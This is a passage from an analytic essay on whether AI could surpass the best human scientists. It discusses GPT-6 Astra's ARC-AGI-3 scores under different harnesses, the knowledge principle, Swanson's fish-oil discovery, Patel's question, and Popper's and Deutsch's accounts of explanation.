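A model plays these games through software called a harness, which sends it each new grid, returns its move to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's models. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the private reasoning from move to move and summarize the history when it gets too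 long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning matters a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra does better with no private reasoning than with a little, likely because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

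TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. The two can also be compared roughly when both have the better memory. When OpenAI tested Sol with retained reasoning and summaries in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the harder private games, so it is far ahead of Sol under either arrangement.

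The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the adapter seems the fairer test of how well a system learns. The human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a learner that can't do that won't learn much. Chollet took a similar position in July, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that every customer can use.

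### A new ability, or practice for the test

The rise took about six months. Either AI systems acquired much of the ability that Chollet said they lacked, or companies trained them on material so close to the test that they could do well on it without that ability.

There is good reason to suspect that models were trained for the older tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this without seeing the private tasks, by having a model invent millions of similar ones and solve them, checking the solutions automatically, and training on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the grids contained only digits and the instructions never mentioned ARC, but in its reasoning the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in the ARC colour code.

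The same trick is harder with ARC-AGI-3. The foundation released only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different. In one of its experiments, researchers wrote special software after studying three public games. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another, so narrow preparation doesn't carry over well. A company could still generate a wide variety of games and train on those, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

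Astra's play is the best evidence that it learned during the games rather than searching blindly. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

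However, a system that needs few moves may still have had a lot of experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in moves with efficiency in learning, but Chollet's formula also counts everything the system brought with it. We can't tell from the score whether Astra's training included a million puzzle games. If it did, Astra resembles system A after its makers had loaded it with knowledge, and the low number of moves overstates its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

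In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models, which he had long argued AI would need. He thinks the main unknown is how robust that ability is outside tasks with checkable answers. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, claims a puzzling 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with the Strands harness, against 30.16 percent without one. If that holds up, either much of the ability was already there in July and only needed a better memory, or the software contributes more to the score than its makers think.

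Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He deserves credit for naming in advance the evidence that would change his mind. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

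The rise in scores probably reflects a real gain in learning on the spot, though practice helped by an unknown amount. Some caution is warranted because models that did well on the grid puzzles scored close to zero on the games at first, which is odd if they had acquired a general ability to handle the unfamiliar. The first scores on the next format will be especially informative, because no one will have had a chance to train for it.

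### Two other measures

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues built a different test, SuperARC, and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil objects that ARC requires a machine to behave like a person, which a very intelligent machine need not do. His own standard is compression. A short program that squares each position in turn produces the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and also predicts the next one, while a program that merely lists the five numbers predicts nothing. SuperARC tests whether models can find such short descriptions, work back from data to what produced them, and continue or generate short sequences.

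Some newer models did worse on it than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that companies tune their models to look intelligent on tests designed around people. If he is right, scores on the ARC puzzles could rise while the more basic ability stays the same or even declines. But his results cannot include Astra, which came out three months after the interview, and a new model can also do worse because its makers changed how it answers by default. He also says that pure language models went further than he had expected, and he credits the recent mathematical results to systems that combine them with symbolic methods.

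*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, took the opposite approach and made human psychology the standard. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a theory descended from Cattell's. Each ability is worth 10 points, and general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning are scored separately. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 points in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. The knowledge score rose only from 8 to 9, but the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7.

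Most of the improvement came without much growth in stored knowledge, which weakens the idea that language models are only libraries. But both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories, which weakens the enthusiasts' case too. Neither could learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday unless an outside program kept a record. Both models are old now, but Astra's two scores suggest that memory still makes an enormous difference.

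### Whether the best scientist must learn from little

On this view, a system that needs many observations to learn will do worse at research than a scientist who needs few, however much it has read. Research deals with things nobody has seen before, and at first there are few observations of them.

Chollet's formula gives a system less credit for skill that depends on prior knowledge, but in science prior knowledge is no disadvantage. Suppose a physicist with twenty years of study can settle a question with three experiments, while a talented beginner would need thirty. The beginner may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but a laboratory would hire the physicist. Research requires getting answers from few new observations, and it makes no difference to the result whether that comes from raw ability or a huge store of knowledge.

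People rely on prior knowledge too. *ARC-AGI-3* says that human reasoning, unlike AI's, is not bound by knowledge of a field, which seems overstated. Chess masters can memorize a position from a real game in a few seconds, but they do little better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random. In 1987 detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from an exploding star, and for decades astronomers had no others from such an event. Astronomers learned a good deal from so few particles because they already had detailed theories of how stars collapse. For the same reason, a machine that had read everything might learn more from a small sample than any person could.

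Reading should help least on questions the literature barely covers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current AI can automate work in any field where the model has enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and it counts drug discovery and some theoretical physics among these fields. In March it judged that AI was still far from the efficient adaptation that leads to "paradigm-shifting innovation". Astra's result makes that judgement less certain, since the games were unfamiliar and came without instructions. But the games always respond in the same way to the same move and show when the player has won, whereas a biologist's cells may behave differently from one day to the next for no reason anyone can find. Tests in which a model must make a known discovery without access to later knowledge are closer to research than the games are.

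Learning from little may not require a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each, and a related version recovered differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. Scientists already knew these equations, and the paper is self-published, but inferring a law from such measurements is much closer to science than solving puzzles is.

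The value of learning from few observations also depends on how expensive or slow each observation is to obtain. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt. Astra made fewer moves than they did by spending far more on thinking about each one. That is well worth doing if a move is a month of telescope time or a clinical trial. Where a move is a cheap simulation or a computer-checkable proof step, a system can learn slowly and make a million attempts, so the best scientist in those fields might be a poor learner by Chollet's standard.

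## Intelligence as accumulated and shared knowledge

Chollet's formula counts an experienced physicist's twenty years of study against the physicist. People who hold the opposite view think those twenty years are most of what makes the physicist intelligent. They think success depends much more on a large stock of facts, methods and skills than on quick reasoning, and that nearly everyone gets most of that stock from other people.

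### The knowledge principle

The classic statement of this view is *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, by the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987). Their "knowledge principle" is that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about that specific task. They define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense range of possibilities. An observer who knew what the problem-solver knows would see a much smaller range, so they joke that intelligence is "in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder".

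Their main evidence was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum helped build for working out molecular structures. The atoms of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom could be connected in almost 43 million ways. Each new source of knowledge reduced the number of candidate structures.

| Knowledge applied | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
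| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

DENDRAL's rules of thumb for mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments, eliminated 91 percent of the remaining structures. First principles then eliminated only 16 percent of what was left, though they might have eliminated more if DENDRAL had applied them earlier. A blind search would have needed a computer millions of times faster, but in 1965 anyone could ask chemists how they worked out structures. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) had already credited much of the program's power to the chemical knowledge that controlled its search.

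The example slightly overstates the role of knowledge. Rules for reading a resonance spectrum are useless without the spectrum, so the fall from a million structures to one reflects new data as well as knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected diminishing returns. They thought 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would make a program competent at many practical tasks, and about as many again would cover most of the rare cases. Beyond that, more knowledge of the same field would help little. If they were right, a model trained on every chemistry paper might not be a much better chemist than an expert who had read the important ones, and its advantage would have to come from knowing other subjects.

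They hypothesized that people who run out of specific knowledge fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. The programs of the 1980s could do neither. Given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles. Lenat later spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Language models acquired much of the same breadth from text, so he was probably right that breadth matters but wrong about how a machine would get it.

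### Inherited knowledge

DENDRAL got its rules from chemists, who had learned most of them from other chemists. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that nearly all human achievement similarly depends on cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge with small improvements, so that each generation starts with more than any individual could invent.

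One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but they didn't fully follow the Yandruwandha preparation method, which limits an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills both died. In the Amazon, people remove cyanide from bitter manioc by grating it, washing it and leaving it to stand for days. Badly prepared manioc can take years to make anyone ill, so no single cook could work out by experiment which steps matter. The tradition therefore contains knowledge that perhaps none of its members understand.

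Henrich also cites a study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning from others.

These cases show that intelligence achieves little without inherited knowledge. They don't show how much it can add to that knowledge, which is the more important question for science. A method of preparing manioc can improve because people copy their healthier neighbours, without anyone knowing why it works, but general relativity didn't come about that way. Einstein did rely on geometry developed by Bernhard Riemann and others, which his friend Marcel Grossmann showed him. Other physicists could have learned the same geometry but didn't produce the theory.

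### Member of the culture or one of its tools

If inherited knowledge matters this much, AI's prospects depend on whether a language model is more like a member of the culture or one of its tools.

The more earlier generations have discovered, the longer a newcomer must study before adding anything. The economist Benjamin Jones called this problem the "burden of knowledge" and found that American inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI removes this burden because it can absorb a whole literature quickly and move between fields more easily than people can. He says AI already does this in mathematics by combining theorems from areas that no human would have thought to connect. If he is right, AI should have its greatest advantage where the literature is largest and the specialists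 are most cut off from one another. He concedes that people may still have to supply some long-term conceptual thinking, though he would bet against that lasting. Reading is also only part of a scientist's training, since much of what a doctoral student learns has never been written down.

Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argue instead, in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), that a language model is a new way for people to use what others have written, like writing, print and libraries, and that it is a mistake to see it as an intelligent agent. They also compare it to markets, where prices summarize information from many people who never meet. Such technologies can change science enormously, as printing did. But on this view, asking when AI will become the best scientist is like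 asking when the library will, because the scientist is still the community that asks the questions, does the experiments and decides what to believe.

The burden of knowledge would then lighten but not disappear. In *Strange Knowledgeability*, Rao observes that once encyclopedias could answer most questions people ask, the rare skill was finding a question without an answer. He also thinks that the more there is to know, the more a person needs to know, because "what you know shapes what you can see." If a language model is a library, its users still need years of study to learn what is worth asking.

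### A discovery made by reading

In 1986 Don Swanson showed that published papers can contain a discovery that nobody has made. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. His subject was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such connections, describes his steps. He began with the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched research on these properties of blood for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. King also mentions findings that platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clump together more in Raynaud's patients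 and less in people who take fish oil. Each fact had been published, but the two groups of researchers didn't read each other's work, and nobody had suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested the idea on 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil capsules. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the cold test no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. These results are encouraging, but different outcomes in two or three patients could have changed them.

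Doctors don't seem to have done much to follow up the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. A search in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) found only five later papers on it. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the fifth found no significant effect in patients with a related disease.

Wren also shows how hard it would have been for a simple program to pick out Swanson's connection. He took nearly 13 million medical records and noted which of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms appeared together. Those terms form about 6.4 billion pairs, of which only 0.17 percent had appeared in the same record. Most of the other pairs are linked through a third term, so there are billions of possible discoveries, almost all of them worthless. When Wren ranked the terms connected to Raynaud's by how many links they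 shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th on a more refined measure.

Wren's program only counted terms that appeared together, so it couldn't tell a food that thins the blood from one that thickens it. A language model can make that distinction, and it was trained on both literatures.

### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorized nearly all human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reproduced a version of his question in February 2025. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure, which is almost exactly Swanson's inference. Patel's question is hard to answer for anyone who thinks intelligence is mostly knowledge.

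Patel may overestimate what a person who had memorized that much would notice. Nobody ever has, so nobody knows. Even someone who knows two facts usually needs some kind of prompt to think of both at once.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who posted the question on Marginal Revolution, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them." By 2025 he was less sure and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. The software engineer Goedecke replied that models have new ideas all the time in a trivial sense, such as when they comment on a draft nobody else has read, but admitted that this isn't what people mean. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) asked whether the models were intelligent or only drawing on stored knowledge, and warned that high exam scores couldn't settle the question because the models might have trained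 on the exam questions.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the most developed reply in *LLM Daydreaming*. He suggested that a model can't get far beyond what it already knows because its weights don't change as it works, and he knew of no one with severe amnesia who had produced a major new idea. People also keep thinking in the background, which is why an idea can come to them in the shower, whereas a model does nothing until someone gives it a task.

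As a remedy, Gwern proposes a loop in which a program picks two facts at random, one model looks for a connection between them, and a second model judges whether the result is interesting. Good results go back into the store, where they can combine with other facts. Nearly all the pairs will produce nothing interesting, and he guesses that the process could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

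Generating ideas may cost much less than testing them. If a model could consider each of Wren's 6.4 billion pairs for a tenth of a cent, one pass would cost about $6.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But if the second model wrongly approved one pair in 10,000, it would produce more than 600,000 false leads, and ruling out each one might take a trial like the one on fish oil. King points out that the literature can supply candidates, but only experiments can show which are correct.

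### Whether the question still stands

Patel's question no longer holds in its 2025 form. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, cites the question and reports that language models have since made new discoveries in many fields. The effect on the total number of discoveries is uneven. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, of which AI demonstrably found at least 18. Mathematics has probably sped up too, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. On seven measures of progress in algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

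Few of these discoveries resemble Swanson's. A system finds a security flaw mainly by examining the program, not by joining two literatures. The mathematical results come closer when they bring together distant theorems. In medicine, Noahpinion describes a project in which thousands of OpenAI's agents studied the effects of disrupting genes in the mouse brain, searched the literature and proposed mechanisms of disease. This is Swanson's method on a much larger scale, but the proposals still need experiments. So a narrower version of Patel's question remains, which is why models that absorbed the medical literature have produced so few connections that turned out to be cures. The cost of testing is probably a large part of the answer. It can't fully explain the unevenness, because algorithms are cheap to test and progress there hasn't clearly sped up.

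The 2026 results also count against some of the earlier replies. Models made discoveries even though they still don't normally update their weights as they work, although many systems now keep notes. Most of the discoveries came after somebody gave a model a problem to work on. Tabarrok's joke has therefore held up better than his later doubts, though only for models much stronger than those of 2023.

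METR suggests that the change may have come from rewarding models for success on tasks with checkable results, in addition to training them on human text. If so, the models improved more by practising how to use their knowledge than by learning new facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer, as they said in 1987, that methods of reasoning are knowledge too. But if every improvement in reasoning counts as new knowledge, the knowledge principle can't be wrong and no longer predicts much.

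The comparison with a library has also become harder to defend, because models can now do work that a library can't. According to an announcement that METR quotes, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked a model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR rightly adds that a simple instruction can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer, so Farrell and colleagues can still argue that the community did an essential part of the work.

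Judging which papers matter may be getting harder. Between January and July 2026, the number of combinatorics papers submitted each month to the main preprint server in mathematics rose from 377 to 743, though METR warns that these counts don't show how many papers contain real discoveries. If AI can write papers but can't reliably judge which ones matter, mathematicians will have to do so, and their burden of knowledge will grow.

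## Intelligence as the making of new explanations

Most discoveries AI had made by mid-2026 began with a problem somebody had set. Some philosophers and physicists think the more important part of science comes earlier, when a person notices that something needs explaining and guesses an explanation that isn't in the data. If they are right, a system could know everything in print, solve every problem it was given, and still be unable to do what Newton or Darwin did.

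### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that scientists derive theories from observations. Velthoven and Marcus (2024; not Gary Marcus) summarize his reasoning in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Popper even denied that another white swan makes the statement more probable. He thought theories start as guesses, which can come from anywhere, including a hunch. Scientists then try to refute a guess by experiment and argument, keep it as long as it survives, and guess again when it fails.

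Few scientists accept Popper's claim that evidence never makes a theory more likely to be true. When measurements at the 1919 eclipse agreed with Einstein's prediction, physicists reasonably became more confident in general relativity. But one can reject that claim and still accept that counting white swans, however many, won't give us an explanation of why they are white.

Velthoven and Marcus point out that AI training raises or lowers probabilities to fit data, and Popper said knowledge does not grow that way. They conclude that AI can help scientists calculate but does not itself formulate new explanations. They are too quick to infer what a system can do from how it was trained. Natural selection has no theories, but it produced humans, who create them.

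The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, added that the guesses worth keeping are good explanations, which are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter, but any other god with any other grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that a future AGI should be free to make its own conjectures.

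Deutsch thinks people can create explanations and no other known system can do so to any degree. His essay *Creative blocks* calls what distinguishes human brains "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he argues that apes have no hint of general intelligence, because gorillas learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what they are for. He believes AGI is possible, but only after philosophers work out how people form and criticize explanations. He compares expecting AGI from current methods to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

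A pocket calculator shows why this might be right. Making it faster or letting it store more numbers brings it no closer to being a computer that can run any program. But knowing that a system either has an ability or lacks it doesn't tell us how the system could acquire it. Our ancestors presumably became able to create explanations through many small changes to an ape's brain. Training also changes how a network works in ways that nobody specifies, so it might produce this ability before anyone understands it. Deutsch's argument shows that AI could improve on tests without getting closer to creating explanations, but it doesn't show that current methods can't produce that ability.

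### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference, using a bag of beans as his example.

| Inference | What we know | What we infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
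| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans came from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Induction can be wrong because the next bean might be black, and abduction can be wrong because the beans on the table might have come from another bag. But of the three, we use only abduction to explain something, in this case how some white beans got onto the table.

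In this example we already know the rule about the bag. A doctor who matches symptoms to a disease also uses known rules, and The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* notes that even sceptics accept that language models can do this. The dispute is about explanations that require a rule nobody has thought of.

### Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot handle such cases. He bases his argument on the history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

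He begins with how well Newton's theory worked. For example, the theory requires a body's resistance to being pushed to match the strength with which gravity pulls on it, and experiments had confirmed this to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moved about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers could attribute this to a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because the same kind of reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

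Zahavy then considers a system that learns by comparing its predictions with observations and changing itself to reduce the error. With Newton's theory, there was almost no error to reduce. Such a system would probably have accounted for Mercury's orbit by adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan, because curved spacetime complicates the theory long before it simplifies it. So induction would not have led to general relativity. Deduction would not have either, because it only draws conclusions from axioms, and the necessary axioms were missing.

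Einstein found them another way. In 1907 he realized that a man falling off a roof would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, where anything the physicist dropped would seem to fall at the same rate, as it does on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside the box, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction because Einstein manipulated an imagined physical situation in his mind. Zahavy thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap because they have words but no physical experience behind them. He has more hope for world models, which are simulations in which an AI system could, for instance, cut an elevator cable and see what happens.

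He grants that language models could plausibly notice that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, and derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. They might even have been faster than Einstein. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they abandoned them for two years because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields.

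Zahavy's argument works well against a program that only fits curves to astronomical data. It works less well against a language model, which is trained by reducing its errors in predicting text or by rewarding it for solving problems. When such a model later works on gravity, it can look for contradictions between theories as well as between theory and observation. Einstein had a serious contradiction between theories, because Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, whereas special relativity lets nothing travel faster than light. He also hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, as he told his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907, and his 1913 theory's failure to do so helped persuade him to abandon that theory.

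Zahavy says the ARC grid puzzles already test the logical part of abduction, and models now do well on those. By his account, then, language models can probably make the logical leap and lack only the ability to simulate physical experience. His evidence that this ability is necessary is mostly one person's account, Einstein's description of his own thinking. The elevator thought experiment can also be described in a paragraph, and physicists had known since Galileo that bodies fall at the same rate. A system limited to text would have had the key fact, though it might not have seen why that fact mattered.

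### Students and sceptics

Thomas Wolf argues in *The Einstein AI model* that AI lacks the willingness to doubt what everyone believes. He writes that he got top marks throughout his education but found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions but struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks companies are building the same kind of student, and expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than the country of geniuses that Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes for. Fortune (2025) reported a later version of his argument, that mastering Go is impressive but inventing such a game would be a bigger challenge.

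Wolf is right that answering exam questions and choosing research questions are different skills, but his examples are less helpful. Einstein failed an entrance exam, but he took it at sixteen, younger than the other candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also counts gene editing with CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as a paradigm shift. It was a brilliant new use for a known mechanism, closer to Swanson's fish oil hypothesis than to relativity. If it counts as a paradigm shift, an AI system could produce one by making connections in the literature.

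*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) argues that new knowledge often requires people to believe more than the evidence supports. One example is powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte observed in 1888 that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. Samuel Langley's attempt failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg think a rational person who went by the evidence would have given up, whereas the Wrights had a theory that broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, which they used to choose their experiments.

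They argue persuasively that a theory helps in deciding what evidence to collect. But the Wrights didn't need to believe more than the evidence supported. Someone who thinks an idea has a 5 percent chance of success can still rationally spend years on it if success would be valuable enough. A machine could make the same calculation without needing to be stubborn.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. They say it would label Galileo delusional, because most texts put the Earth at the centre. A model that only repeated the majority view would do that. But by 1633 Galileo had published the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system could not explain, so a model able to weigh arguments would have had good reason to reject that view. Felin and Holweg doubt that language models can reason like this and cite Chollet's ARC puzzles as a challenge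 for them, but that evidence is now out of date. They allow that future systems might acquire the abilities they describe.

The cholera example in Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* is more convincing. In 1849 William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners in low-lying districts, and he blamed foul air that collected there. Those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have found a waterborne microbe that nobody had recorded. This limits any system confined to existing data, though it is less of a problem for an agent that can ask for more. A few years later, John Snow built his case that water spread cholera by finding out which company supplied each house.

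### Whether AI physics is moving away from theory

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues think AI is going through the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles. Kepler then found equations that fitted the planets' orbits, and Newton found principles from which such equations followed. In the 1970s, AI programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations. The most celebrated recent systems, including AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, make excellent predictions without producing explicit equations.

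Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They find AI discoveries in the first two categories and none in the third. They attribute the trend away from equations and towards prediction to what people choose to build, because prediction gives useful results sooner, and don't claim that it reflects a limit of AI. The trend also depends on which systems one picks. Some of their own recent examples go against it, such as the formulas for how particles scatter that language models helped find in 2026.

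They don't think creativity is the problem either, and they cite an OpenAI model that combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove a conjecture by Erdős. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce, but AI lacks the judgement to tell which ones deserve years of work. Top physicists judge this by intuition and rarely write down how, so models have little to learn from. If they are right, giving models a physical simulator, as Zahavy suggests, would supply more ideas without much improving the choice among them.

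### Whether AlphaEvolve makes conjectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves programs by variation and selection. People supply a problem and a way to score solutions automatically. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, the system runs and scores the results, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

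This looks a lot like Popper's account of how knowledge grows, which *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) describes as an evolutionary process of conjecture and refutation. Popper let guesses come from anywhere, so his account gives little reason to object to guesses from a language model.

Zahavy objects that AlphaEvolve needs a score to guide it, whereas Einstein had none. Deutsch could add that a successful program is not an explanation. Natural selection produced the eye without producing a theory of optics, and a program that needs only 48 multiplications doesn't explain why 48 is enough. These are good reasons to say that AlphaEvolve makes and tests conjectures about solutions to problems that people have set, but doesn't make explanations.

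The obstacle to going further is scoring the explanations, which people have no general method for either. Djajadikerta observes that in 1905 Einstein's theory and Hendrik Lorentz's, which kept the ether, fitted the known data about equally well, so a score for accuracy would not have separated them. A score for simplicity would have favoured J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, which was simple but wrong. A score for agreement with existing science would have counted against Einstein's theory.

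Shalyt and colleagues suggest a partial solution. An AI system would propose provisional axioms, use algebra software to work out their consequences, and treat both contradictions and mismatches with data as errors to reduce. In 1907, such a system could have worked on the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, even though the planets' predicted positions had hardly any errors. So far this is mostly a proposal. If it worked, variation and selection would come much closer to what Popper had in mind.

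### Whether most scientists meet the standard

Wolf guesses that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year. If there are two a year and each depends on five people, about 400 people would contribute to one over forty years. UNESCO counted nearly nine million researchers in 2018, so fewer than one in 20,000 would qualify. Failing a standard that almost every scientist fails doesn't show that AI isn't a scientist, although the standard may be fair for judging the very best.

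Even that is doubtful. Shalyt and colleagues put the Standard Model of particle physics, a great achievement of the twentieth century, in category B, and Robert Laughlin's Nobel Prize-winning theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect in category A. An AI system could therefore do better physics than nearly every living physicist without ever inventing a framework. Wolf might answer that such work matters little, since he calls everything apart from paradigm shifts "mostly noise", but Einstein's leap relied on patient measurements showing that different bodies fall at the same rate.

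Deutsch avoids this difficulty because he thinks everyone can create explanations. A mechanic creates one when he works out why a car stalls only in wet weather. But then it is hard to see why a language model isn't creating one when it works out why a program crashes only on certain computers, tests its guess and revises it. Deutsch could say that the model merely searches among familiar kinds of cause, but so do most mechanics.

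People who hold this view therefore have to choose between a standard that most good scientists fail and one that current systems arguably pass. The higher standard is more relevant to whether AI will surpass the best scientists, if "best" means the few who change what their field takes for granted.

### What would refute the view

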